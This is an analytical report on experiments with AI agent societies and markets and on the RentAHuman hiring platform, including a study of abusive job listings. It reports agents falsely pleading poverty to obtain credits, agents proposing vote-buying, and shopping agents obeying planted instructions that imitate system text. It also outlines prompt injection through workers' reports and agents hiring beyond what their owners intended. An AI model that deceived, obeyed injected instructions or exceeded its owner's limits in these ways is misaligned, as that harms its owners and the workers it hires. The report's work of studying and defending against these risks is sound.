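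Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had adopted. The lowest figure came from a population of 48, so it represents a single agent. An attacker might therefore need only a few planted accounts to change how a group of agents behaves, without hacking or hidden instructions. However, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and an agent has nothing at stake when it chooses a letter, so a convention that protects an owner's money might be much harder to change.

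Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the naming game is a classic design, so the models may have learned from their training data how it goes. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that populations do not always converge on the same letter, which is hard to explain if the models are reciting a known result. This answers only part of the objection, because a model could have learned the strategy of keeping what works and copying after a failure, and that strategy would lead to different letters in different runs. The dispute matters for the claim that agents invent conventions, but it matters less for someone running a platform, because the agents end up with a shared convention wherever they got the strategy.

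### Small societies, run for longer

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more options than a naming game, which has only one move. The researchers work for Emergence AI, the company that built the platform. They placed ten agents in a simulated town with over 40 locations, more than 120 tools, and live news and weather. Agents could draft laws, vote and exchange credits that paid for their computing. They could also steal, fight and burn down buildings, though the rules forbade it. The experiment ran for 15 days in five towns, four with a single model each and a fifth with all four models.

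| Model | Agents left after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes rose steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; nobody left within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes and no votes |
| All four mixed | 3 | The most voting and the most trade |

These striking contrasts come from one run per condition, which Akkil and colleagues present as representative. They ran each configuration "several times" but don't give the number. They write that each town's general character was consistent across runs while the figures varied, and they make no statistical claims about which model is better. They also chose cheaper models instead of each company's best. The table is therefore good evidence that the choice of model can change what happens to a society, but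 it doesn't reliably show how any of these models usually behaves.

The payment records are more useful here. In the mixed town, agents gave each other an average of 4.4 credits per agent per day, compared with 0.8 in the Claude town. Agents obtained some of these credits by lying. An agent would say that it had no credits and was about to shut down, and ask several others for one credit each, when the ledger showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such pleas in the Claude town, where no agent had committed a crime. They confirmed between three and seven in each of the other towns that had survivors, and in the Grok town before all its agents were gone. A willingness to rescue others, like the one Zhang and Shang observed, can also be exploited.

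Agents proposed far more corrupt deals than they completed. Those in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, agents completed no bribes and only two trades for votes, and in one of those trades the recipient publicly refunded the money. Someone who monitored only the messages would have reported widespread corruption. An automated classifier made a related mistake when it labelled truthful reports of theft and arson as fabrications.

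The towns also let agents build their own services. Any agent could write and propose a new tool, which became available to everyone if the vote passed. In 15 days, agents across the five towns produced only two such tools and used them nine times in total.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tracks money in more detail. It models the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents, 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items, and its software accounts for every rupee. Agents worked shifts, bought food and, in some cases, owned businesses where they could set prices and wages. The analysis covers 91 runs, compared with Zhang and Shang's 25 worlds, but each main condition had nine runs instead of the planned 30.

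Regmi and colleagues compared towns with few tourists to towns with 12 times as many. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busier towns, where more businesses made a sale (458 instead of 304) and each took roughly three times as much. Wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that chance could easily explain. Workers received 20 per cent of revenue in the busier towns, compared with 90 per cent in the quieter ones. Owners changed about 0.3 per cent of menu prices however busy the town was.

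The agents bought and sold all day, but prices hardly moved, so unlike the price of tin in Hayek's example, they conveyed no information about the tourists. Owners had a command for changing prices and used it about 18 times in some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the starting menu was sticky by design, and they did not test whether a reminder to owners would have changed the outcome. The experiment shows that a market can be busy without a working price system, but not that agents are unable to run one.

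Gifts of money barely circulated either. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7 per cent of it 13 simulated days later. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. Replacing the language model changed every outcome the researchers measured and cut the median agent's wealth by 23 per cent, but removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. Both were fairly small models that anyone can download, so agents with stronger models might spend and set prices differently.

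### A marketplace with dishonest sellers

In all these worlds, the agents dealt with others much like themselves. But agents that buy things for their owners will meet sellers who want to mislead them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, tested how well agents cope with such sellers.

Bansal and colleagues created up to 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, and gave each one an agent. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, questioned businesses, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers valued a fully satisfied request at twice the average price of the items, and anything less at zero. If a meal costs $20 on average, an agent that buys it for $18 at a suitable restaurant leaves its customer $22 better off.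 If the restaurant has no live music, the customer is $18 worse off.

With a perfect search engine that returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they had to choose from.

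The agents' haste may partly explain this. When three proposals arrived one after another, agents took the first between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. It was smaller for GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent, a ratio of 4.5, but every model had the bias. A restaurant in such a market gains more from replying quickly than from serving good food, and a fraudster can exploit the same bias by replying before honest sellers do.

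In the manipulation tests, some businesses invented awards or customer reviews in their descriptions, falsely warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or planted text that looked like a system instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini sent the dishonest restaurant an average of 1.6 out of 3 payments when the planted instructions were most aggressive. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that had planted instructions.

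Those models are now old, but several later experiments on the same weaknesses have also found a preference for whatever comes first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how large a price premium a marketing phrase can offset, found this bias to be strong among shopping agents. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the opening offer in a market also pulled the other side's offers towards it, although the rules didn't require agents to take it into account. *PriceBench* (2026) treats the bias as a problem to resolve first, because a model's choices can't reveal what it actually prefers while it still favours the first proposal.

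Training can reduce the bias. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an untrained seller that pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, and never approached another who could have paid about $40. A trained seller tested all three buyers before choosing one. In one example, it captured 85 per cent of the available gain, compared with 1.5 per cent for the untrained seller.

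The evidence on persuasion is less reassuring than Microsoft's results for the best models. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose between a well-known brand and an invented one with identical specifications. They chose the invented brand 50 to 73 per cent of the time when it claimed clinical trials or satisfied customers, but only 10 to 13 per cent of the time when it used open sales pressure, such as warnings of scarcity. These rates probably overstate the effect in a market where sellers differ in price and quality, because the models had little else to go on. They still suggest that agents are more vulnerable to plausible false claims than to open sales pressure.

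### From conditions to frequencies

Each of these experiments depends on rules that somebody wrote. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) tests how much the rules matter by giving the same four buyers and four sellers different ways to trade. When the agents bargained in pairs, they agreed on sensible prices but missed many mutually beneficial deals. Other rules, such as posted prices, gave different results with the same agents and goods. Findings about agents in markets therefore partly reflect the design of the market tested.

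The experiments are also limited by their small scale. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a strong recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, in groups of 12 to 20, and describes its systems as "not markets, not deployments". Zhang and Shang's groups were even smaller. Their 86 transfers are not independent, because agents in the same world react to each other, so Zhang and Shang rightly treat each world as one observation. That leaves 12 observations for the main result and four for each variation, from two model families.

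Within those limits, the experiments identify conditions under which exchange appears. Agents gave energy away when others needed it to continue, and largely stopped when others did not need it. They offered work for votes when winning an election gave the winner control over work. Similar pressures exist outside the laboratory, for instance on iLands, where agents must pay for their own computing. But an experimenter gives every agent a balance, a payment command and five neighbours in the same position. Each owner of an OpenClaw agent decides whether it gets a wallet, how much it may spend and whom it can reach, and most of those choices are private. Running more simulations therefore cannot show how often real agents meet the conditions for trade, or how often they trade when they do.

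## How people are hired by software: RentAHuman in use

RentAHuman involves real money and real workers, unlike the simulated economies. The company publishes the commands agents use to hire people and the number of people who have signed up, but it publishes much less about who is hiring.

### The founders and the first jobs

Alexander Liteplo, then an engineer at the cryptocurrency project UMA Protocol, launched RentAHuman with Patricia Tani, also a software engineer. According to tportal's *Web stranica na kojoj AI agenti zapošljavaju ljude?*, a Croatian news report from 5 February 2026, he built it with a "Ralph loop", in which several agents running on Anthropic's Claude models repeat their tasks until the code is finished. Agents therefore wrote much of the site's code. Liteplo then promoted the site heavily on X.

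At first it was hard to tell how serious Liteplo was. The slogan was "Robots need your body", and The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick. But Built In describes both founders as convinced that AI will surpass human intelligence and evolve beyond human control. Liteplo told Wired he hoped people would have a moment to appreciate what humans can do before this happened. He also ruled out issuing a cryptocurrency for the site because it would be too stressful and could put users' money at risk.

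Some of the first jobs were jokes about the site itself. An AI called Symbient offered $100 for someone to stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". A group of AIs from mydeadinternet.com offered $5 for photographs of things an AI would find fascinating or confusing. Symbient's job does involve a capability gap, since software can't hold a sign, but the joke also depended on that gap. Another poster's job, collecting a registered package from a post office, is a better example of a task that an owner might need done anyway.

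### From search to payment

Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a copy of the company's instructions for its MCP software, also uses a job involving a package as its example. The job pays $35 for about an hour's work, and the worker must have valid identification.

The agent first needs an account. It can register itself with a name and an email address and receive an API key, a secret code that identifies it to the site, or it can generate a short pairing code for its owner to enter on the website. It then searches for people by skill, name or maximum hourly rate, and reads their profiles and reviews. For the package, it can post a bounty, a task with a price that anyone may apply for, and accept one applicant. It can also write to one person, agree on terms, and create a job for them alone. The same commands can hire up to 500 people for one task.

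The agent's owner usually becomes involved at payment. When an agent hires a particular person through an ordinary account, the software returns a link to a checkout page run by the payment company Stripe. Somebody must pay there to put the money in escrow, where neither party can take it until the job is settled. Enterprise accounts skip the deposit and pay after confirming that the work is complete. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a July profile of the company's interfaces, also lists payment in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and spending controls for wallets. An agent with its own funded wallet might therefore be able to pay without sending its owner a link.

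The worker collects the package and submits whatever proof the job requires, such as a photograph. According to RentAHuman, the person or agent who posted the job reviews the proof and releases the money. Built In describes a fully automatic version in which the agent's software determines that the task succeeded and triggers the payment. If the poster does nothing, the money goes to the worker two days after the deadline, according to Open Skill Index's *rentahuman*, a copy of one of the site's skills. A dissatisfied poster can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator decides.

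Automatic release protects workers from an employer who disappears, but it also pays a worker who submits a false photograph to an agent that nobody is watching. Escrow doesn't protect workers before the poster accepts their application. Mehta and Deshkumar made one trial application as part of their study of the site's listings. They did the requested task and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid them.

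The software also gives each agent a pair of cryptographic keys, which, according to the instructions, make the agent impossible to impersonate. The keys can show that two messages came from someone holding the same secret file, but not whether that someone is an agent or whether an owner dictated the messages. Anyone who copies the file can sign as the agent, a risk noted in an automated security review of Liteplo's own OpenClaw skill.

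### Counting workers and employers

The Biggish's *RentAHuman.ai lets AI agents hire humans via API for physical tasks* reported 324 people available and five agents connected in RentAHuman's first days. Soon afterwards, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported the site's claim of more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents. By these figures, the number of people per agent rose from about 65 to about 1,000.

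Many of those people were not ready to work. At that stage, workers had to connect a cryptocurrency wallet to receive money, and The News International mentioned reports that few had done so. *Rent-a-Human*, Landes's article for Gadget Review, contrasts a claimed 70,000 workers with only 83 visible profiles. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the site may have displayed only some of its profiles.

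The number of sign-ups kept growing. In June, a headline in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *700 ألف موظف يعملون لدى رجل الأعمال "الذكاء الاصطناعي"* (2026), described the people who had signed up as 700,000 employees working for AI. Not everyone who signed up was looking for work. JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) was written by someone who signed up mostly out of curiosity.

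| Date in 2026 | People signed up, as claimed by the company or its founder | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First night | over 130 | The Decoder |
| First 48 hours | 10,000 | The Decoder |
| 5 February | over 117,000 | tportal |
| 20 February | 539,000 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| March | nearly 600,000 | Built In |
| June | 700,000 | Al Bayan |
| July | over 776,000 | JURIST |
| Latest home page | over 787,000 | RentAHuman |

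More than two-thirds of the latest total had signed up in the first three weeks, when the site was a novelty and news outlets around the world were covering it. Sources also describe the total differently. The home page refers to "profiles", JURIST refers to people who have signed up, and API Evangelist's profile from July lists more than 650,000 "verified humans". None of these figures shows how many people have recently worked or been paid.

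The company's figure for jobs caused more confusion. We Got This Covered, citing Newsweek, reported that the site had handed out nearly 11,500 bounties to workers. On 20 February, the home page showed 12,049 "total bounties", but Mehta and Deshkumar found only 303 public listings. Some of these were for hundreds of workers each, and the places in all 303 added up to exactly 12,049. The site was therefore probably counting places on offer, filled or not.

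Completed jobs are harder to find. Posters had marked 37 of the 303 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no filled places. The latest home page doesn't show how many jobs have been completed or how many agents are hiring.

RentAHuman's reported revenue doesn't show that people completed jobs through the site. In *RentAHuman*, a company profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. But *rentahuman.ai*, the OpenClaw skill he published for the site, required users to buy a verification subscription at $9.99 a month before they could create an API key. About 2,000 subscriptions would bring in $20,000 a month without any completed jobs. The profile does not break down the revenue, so some of it may have come from other sources.

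The skill had been downloaded 670 times when the site was advertising over 500,000 workers. Agents can also connect through the MCP software or the API, so the download count doesn't measure the number of employers, but it does suggest that far fewer people were equipping agents to hire workers than were offering themselves for hire.

### What workers found

The best-known test of the site is by Wired reporter Reece Rogers, whose account Ars Technica republished. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises his two days on the site. Rogers set his rate at only $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, so he began applying for jobs. He applied for one that offered $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, but never heard back.

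An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, Adi sent ten messages in 24 hours and emailed him. On his third attempt he accepted a job, but he finished the two days without earning anything.

The podcast and flower jobs were both advertising. The agent may have written all the messages about the flowers, but a start-up stood to gain from the delivery. Sending reminders takes an agent almost no effort, so one that writes again whenever a worker hesitates can harass the worker without anyone intending it. The company's instructions now limit notification emails to one per recipient every four hours, but that does not by itself limit messages on the site.

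David Montgomery, an AI engineer in Denver, had one of the most viewed profiles on the site. The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do ‘Meatspace’ Tasks*, which draws on an article in Nature, reports that he had received mostly spam, some of it with dangerous links. A few messages seemed genuine but did not suit him. He also applied for simple jobs, including one that paid $1 for upvoting a social media post, and got no replies. Montgomery was working on a similar site, so he wasn't a disinterested observer, but his experience resembles Rogers's.

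His spam illustrates a risk to workers unrelated to the jobs themselves. People who advertise on the site expect messages from strangers, and may expect them to read as if software wrote them. A fraudster can exploit this without hiring anyone or connecting an agent.

Even ordinary errands could fail. According to Landes, a $40 job to collect a package from a post office attracted 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. The theory predicts a market for this kind of task. Landes gives no reason for the failure. The poster may never have chosen anyone, or the post office may have refused to release the package to a stranger.

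Some people offered skills that few job posters wanted. Scientists had advertised expertise in fields such as immunology, but as of 13 February Nature had found no public job posted by an agent that required specific scientific skills. Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents* describes a man with access to moving trucks who charged $50 an hour, and someone called Conic who offered to help agents make moral judgements. These accounts all come from the site's early weeks, and workers may have done better since. They are still more informative about the work than the company's totals, because the people involved tried to get hired.

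### A broader business

Y Combinator accepted RentAHuman into its spring 2026 group of start-ups. Its profile lists three staff and names only Liteplo as a founder. The company says its mission is to use AI to create jobs and coordinate workers around the world. Its examples have become more commercial and include recording household chores to train robots, photographing the insides of shops and finding people for a video shoot. The company also mentions an "AI-managed laundromat", one of several live projects from which it hopes to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures.

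The home page is now titled "Hire humans for any task" and offers sign campaigns, user tests and comparisons of product designs. A visitor can choose a worker personally or let an agent do it. Dallas Innovates noted in February that people could already post jobs by hand, but human customers are now much more prominent. They can also pay by card, whereas early reports described payment only in cryptocurrency.

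Agents can't hire people for some of the work. The MCP instructions describe ongoing data-collection programmes for specialised partners, but the commands for creating them are deliberately left out of the tools available to agents. People join these programmes through the website. This work may well be useful to robotics companies, but it isn't an example of an agent noticing that it needs help and hiring someone.

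Several other companies offer similar services. Y Combinator also backs Humwork, which promises to connect a stuck agent with a human expert in under 30 seconds. *Human Pages* describes an MCP server through which agents can search for workers by skill, location or equipment and pay them, by default in cryptocurrency. RentHuman, listed on the directory Glama, adds a 20 per cent fee to the worker's reward and pays the worker only after the customer approves the job. Glama also lists several others, including one for errands, address checks and photographs of shopfronts in Russia.

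These services show that several founders expect agents to need people, but a founder can publish an MCP server before finding any customers. Pkg Stats' *analoglabor-mcp* documents another rival, AnalogLabor. The same name appeared as a display name on the busiest MCP account in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample. The match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, that account belonged to a competitor, and its agent-style job postings on RentAHuman would be poor evidence of ordinary demand from agents.

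### How much demand comes from agents

RentAHuman is good evidence that agents lack physical abilities and that many people will offer to supply them, but much weaker evidence that agents go looking for those people. Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the web page, the channel intended for people. Mehta and Deshkumar also found several listings that an agent may have posted on its own, including requests from an account named after a coding assistant, but they could not rule out that a person was behind them.

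Chris Benner, who studies technological change at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told reporters that people appeared to be instructing the agents, and that the money came from those people too. The checkout links are consistent with people supplying the money. But an owner can pay for a job that the agent thought of. An agent told to run a laundromat may work out for itself that it needs a person to fetch detergent, whereas an owner who tells an agent to hire a person for $35 has already made the decision. The laundromat is therefore a more promising place to look for autonomous hiring than the public listings, although Y Combinator's profile does not show which decisions the agent made.

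Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, doubted that the site was very different from TaskRabbit or Upwork. He said people could already use AI to hire workers on any website, and RentAHuman had "just made it a little easier" to connect an agent. By Coase's reasoning, making a transaction easier can be enough to create a market. But early evidence shows plenty of applicants and very few confirmed hires. If finding workers had been the main obstacle, completed jobs should have followed once the site removed it. This suggests that the harder problems were checking the work, trusting the other side, and finding errands that owners wanted to pay for.

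## What 303 job listings show about abuse

The main evidence of how people have tried to misuse RentAHuman comes from 303 job listings, which also show how little of the site's traffic came from software. Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded the listings from the site's public interface on 20 February 2026. They found offers to pay for fake accounts, for impersonating someone in job interviews, and for help with one-time login codes.

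Each record contains the job's title and description, the price, the number of places, the number of applicants and the poster's account ID. The listings are good evidence of what posters asked for, but because private messages are not included, they rarely show whether anyone did the work. All the listings date from the launch period, 5 to 20 February, and 57 per cent are from the first five days.

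### Sorting the listings

Two coders read every listing separately and marked whether it was relevant to security. They disagreed about 24 and discussed those, and if they still could not agree they left the listing out of the abuse count. They then sorted the relevant listings into six classes. To allow for agreement by luck, Mehta and Deshkumar report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

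kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They report a kappa of 0.86 for the first step and 0.81 for the second. The first figure can't be right if the coders disagreed 24 times, which would mean they agreed on 279 of 303 listings, or 92 per cent. Even if each coder had marked half the listings as relevant, which makes chance agreement about as low as it can be, kappa would be only 0.84. If each had marked about 50, it would be roughly 0.7. That is still decent agreement, but the discrepancy is a reason to check the study's other figures.

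Mehta and Deshkumar determined how each listing reached the site from the start of the poster's account ID, which the server sets according to how the poster logs in. They traced 47 listings to ten MCP accounts and 52 to 18 API keys. These 99 listings, 32.7 per cent of the total, came through programmatic channels. The share was about 39 per cent in the first five days and 24 per cent afterwards.

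Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7 per cent) came from programmatic channels. Mehta and Deshkumar call this share a lower bound because a program can also operate a web browser, but the share posted by agents could be lower, since a person can use an API key too. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels, so the label did not help workers find out who was hiring them.

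### Signs of automation

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three signs that software had posted the jobs, one of which was speed. Among listings from programmatic channels, 42 per cent of successive posts were less than a minute apart, compared with 17 per cent on the web page. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which is hard to do by typing.

They also searched for reused templates and found 55 groups of listings with nearly identical titles. This is weaker evidence, because people copy and paste. In *Bad Job*, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino of the US Federal Trade Commission studied three small task sites in 2020. A single employer had posted more than 40 per cent of the jobs they saw on one site, Microworkers, and many of those differed only in small details.

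The remaining sign was a callback address, a web address where a program receives results. Several listings required workers to phone an institution and submit the answer to such an address. Some of the addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which on any computer means "this computer". Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably take this as a sign that a program was running on the poster's machine. But a worker who opened the address would have reached their own computer, so the answer would never have arrived. This looks more like unfinished software than the working "closed-loop system" they describe. Callbacks are not suspicious in themselves, and API Evangelist lists them as a normal feature of RentAHuman's API.

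None of the three signs proves that an agent decided to post anything. A person could write 20 jobs in a spreadsheet and upload them with a short script, and the listings would show all three signs. The sample of programmatic posters is also small. The five busiest accounts posted 49 of the 99 listings, so the habits of a few people or programs could account for most of the pattern.

The most suggestive listing offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and included the sentence "I need a body." It gave detailed measurements and came from an account that posted jobs less than two minutes apart. A language model may well have written the text, but an owner could have asked it to write in the robot's voice.

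### Six kinds of abuse

| Class | Listings | Median price per worker | Most places in one listing | What the poster wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | 100 | New email or financial accounts |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 | Someone to attend interviews and meetings under another identity |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | 10 | Photographs, phone checks, or contact with a named person |
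| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | 500 | Follows and comments |
| Login codes | 1 | $60 | 1 | Help with one-time codes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | 50 | Sign-ups at financial sites through the poster's link |

One impersonation job offered $1,800 for about 30 hours' work and demanded "discretion and confidentiality at all times". In the account fraud class, one poster offered $150 for each verified financial account. Mehta and Deshkumar compare this to recruiting money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The worker runs a serious risk, because investigators who follow the money will find the worker's name on the account. The referral jobs also required workers to pass an identity check, so the poster could collect a bonus for each new customer.

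The largest class, with 12 listings, is the least convincing evidence of abuse. Seven of the listings asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another asked for photographs of a glacier with location data attached, and another for a cold drink to be delivered to a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar included these because the same methods could help someone watch a building or find a victim. That is a sensible reason to study them, but the paper reports no evidence that any of these nine listings involved harm to anyone. Without them, the count falls from 35 to 26, or about 9 per cent of all listings. A more worrying listing in the same class asked a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person.

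The median cost was $25 per worker across nearly all the listings, including harmless ones. The study's summary wrongly gives this figure as the median for all six kinds of abuse. For the four kinds that account for 30 of the 35 abusive listings, the medians were between $1 and $13.

Most of the abuse also took place online, although Mehta and Deshkumar stress the site's physical reach. Only 14 listings required someone to be present at a particular place. Mehta and Deshkumar give this as 8.3 per cent of the total, but 14 of 303 is 4.6 per cent.

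### Three possible attackers

A malicious person can use the site's API to recruit many workers quickly. Mehta and Deshkumar count this kind of attacker as observed, and some listings, such as one asking strangers to open 100 accounts with a shared password, leave little doubt about malicious intent. Software may have posted the listings, but a person could easily have made the plan.

An agent might also hire someone in a way that its owner did not expect or approve. Mehta and Deshkumar call this "partially observed", citing the Barcelona drink and seven software and design jobs from an account named after a coding assistant. That label seems to overstate the evidence, because the owner may have welcomed the help with the design work. An investigator would need to see an agent's instructions to show that it had exceeded them.

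Finally, an attacker could take control of somebody else's agent through prompt injection. An agent that hires people has to read worker profiles, messages and finished work written by strangers. A worker could submit a report containing a hidden instruction to post another job. The attacker would not need an account that can hire people, and the site's records would name the agent's innocent owner as the employer.

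Mehta and Deshkumar found no listings from hijacked agents and describe the threat as theoretical. But such a listing may look exactly like any other, so finding none is only weak evidence that this had not happened.

### Seeing one step

A worker hired to phone a library might be helping to correct an online map or to plan a burglary, and the job description would be the same. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that agents could use such jobs to commit physical crimes through the people they hire. It describes how responsibility is spread along the chain from user to agent to worker.

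Employers could hide the purpose of a job long before AI agents existed. Yeung and colleagues warned that workers on sites for small tasks might be unable to recognise a problematic job from its description. But somebody on those sites usually knew the purpose. An agent may pass on a task without being told what it is for, and if an attacker has hijacked the agent, its owner doesn't know either. A cautious worker who asks the employer could therefore get a wrong answer even if the employer is honest.

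Employers did not always need to conceal the abuse to attract applicants. The listing for help with login codes received 79 applications, one for email accounts received 87, and one of the impersonation jobs received 72, while the median listing received 29. Some applicants may not have understood the risk, and others may have applied to everything, but more information about the employer would not have put off every applicant.

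### Working before anyone has hired you

For the unpaid trial application, one of the researchers followed an Instagram page before being hired, so the poster gained a follower without paying. Mehta and Deshkumar call this "engage-then-ghost". It works best when a job pays little, has many places, and can be done from the public description alone. A poster who offers $1 each for 500 follows could save up to $500 by accepting nobody. This would not work for the job of collecting a package from the post office, because the worker needs details from the poster to collect it.

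It is unclear how often this happens. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that posters exploit the weakness systematically, because nearly all the listings marked as completed had no filled places. But a poster might also close a listing after finding help elsewhere or changing their mind. Mehta and Deshkumar do not report whether the Instagram listing asked applicants to do the work first. RentAHuman's home page now lists choosing a worker as a step before submitting proof, and a worker who waited to be chosen would avoid this loss.

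Some listings could never have been filled because they were posted by people advertising themselves for work. Wilkins reported this in February in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work*, citing a Swiss architect and another person who promised, "I do anything". If many of the 303 listings were of this kind, abuse made up a larger share of the real jobs than the percentages suggest.

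The study's figures on hiring conflict. According to the text, 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4 per cent, were filled or partly filled. That is impossible, since 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 appears to be the number of filled places, because 194 of them came from nine listings. But 295 would be 2.4 per cent of the 12,049 places on offer, whereas a table in the study gives 0.8 per cent, or about 100 places.

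The text gives the number of applications as 50,953, but the same table gives 29,953. The lower figure is more likely correct because it equals the sum of the three channels and fits the percentages beside it. On either count, tens of thousands of applications led to a few hundred hires at most.

A worker can also lose money after being hired. According to The Decoder, the job that Wired's reporter accepted on his third attempt offered 50 cents for each flyer he put up. He took a taxi to collect the flyers, and his contact changed the meeting point on the way. When he arrived, he was told that the flyers weren't ready, and escrow would not have covered his taxi fare.

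### Seven simple rules

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules to test whether basic screening could catch abusive listings. Three looked for words associated with creating accounts, sharing passwords, or bypassing login checks. Others looked for payment or contact outside the site, demands for secrecy, and campaigns to gain followers. The last rule caught the most, flagging 35 listings that offered many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, and Mehta and Deshkumar judged only one to be a false alarm.

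That would make 51 abusive listings, but the six classes add up to 35. The coders were supposed to put every security-relevant listing in a class, so at least 16 are unaccounted for. If the true number is 35, then 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms, about a third instead of 2 per cent. Mehta and Deshkumar also report that the rules caught every listing the coders had marked, but it is hard to see which rule would have caught the glacier photographs.

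The test was an easy one. Mehta and Deshkumar already knew what the abusive listings looked like when they wrote the rules, and they tried the rules on those same listings. A fair test would use new ones. The researchers also left obvious spam and test posts out of the count of false alarms. They argue that writing the rules after the coders had finished prevented circularity. It did stop the rules from influencing most of the coding, though the coders added two listings after a rule flagged them.

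A careful poster could easily evade the rules. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that someone could reword a request, keep the conversation inside the site's messaging system, or split a large job into several small ones. A language model could do the rewording for every listing at almost no cost. The rules are therefore reasonable mainly as a first filter against careless posters.

Automatic checks would still have been an improvement. Listings that openly asked for 100 accounts stayed up for their full term, and several problematic listings carried the site's "certified" badge. In 2011, researchers at UC San Diego had already used a statistical model to group hundreds of thousands of job descriptions from Freelancer.com by topic, and found that it could automate much of the monitoring for abuse.

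Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend limits on how fast an account can post, honest labels for automated posters, and human approval for risky jobs. Approval by the agent's owner is the most useful of these against a hijacked agent, because it doesn't depend on spotting anything odd in the listing. Some software already allows it. Sazabi, whose agent can connect to RentAHuman, lets owners make that connection read-only or switch individual hiring tools on and off.

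The study has not passed peer review. Mehta and Deshkumar posted it on 23 February 2026, and no revised version, replication or public reply from RentAHuman appears to have followed. They promised to release their scripts and to give researchers at institutions controlled access to the listings, which would be enough to resolve most of the contradictions. A similar company has responded to outside research before. CIO's *Freelance hacking site vows to clean up dodgy listings* reported that a marketplace for hiring hackers promised to clean up its listings after the Stanford researcher Jonathan Mayer analysed 7,200 projects on the site.

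### What the agent interface adds

Abusive work was common on freelance sites long before AI agents could hire anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar cite an earlier estimate that about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com were abusive. The estimate comes from *Dirty Jobs*, by Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, who collected 842,199 jobs posted between 2004 and 2011. They sorted a random sample of 2,000 by hand and classed 29.2 per cent of it as "dirty".

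More than half of those jobs were for search engine optimisation, mostly writing articles and placing links to push a website up the search results. Mehta and Deshkumar have no category for this work, and without it the Freelancer.com figure falls to about 14 per cent. The figure for RentAHuman is 12 per cent if 35 listings were abusive and 17 per cent if 51 were. The two sites are much alike overall, and also in particular kinds of job.

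| | Freelancer.com, 2004–2011 | Three small task sites, 2020 | RentAHuman, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs classified | 2,000 | 2,609 | 303 |
| Supplying accounts | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Social media activity | 1.7% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Typical price of an account | $0.30 | $0.80 | $13 |
| Typical price of a follower | $0.02–0.04 | $0.13 | $1 |

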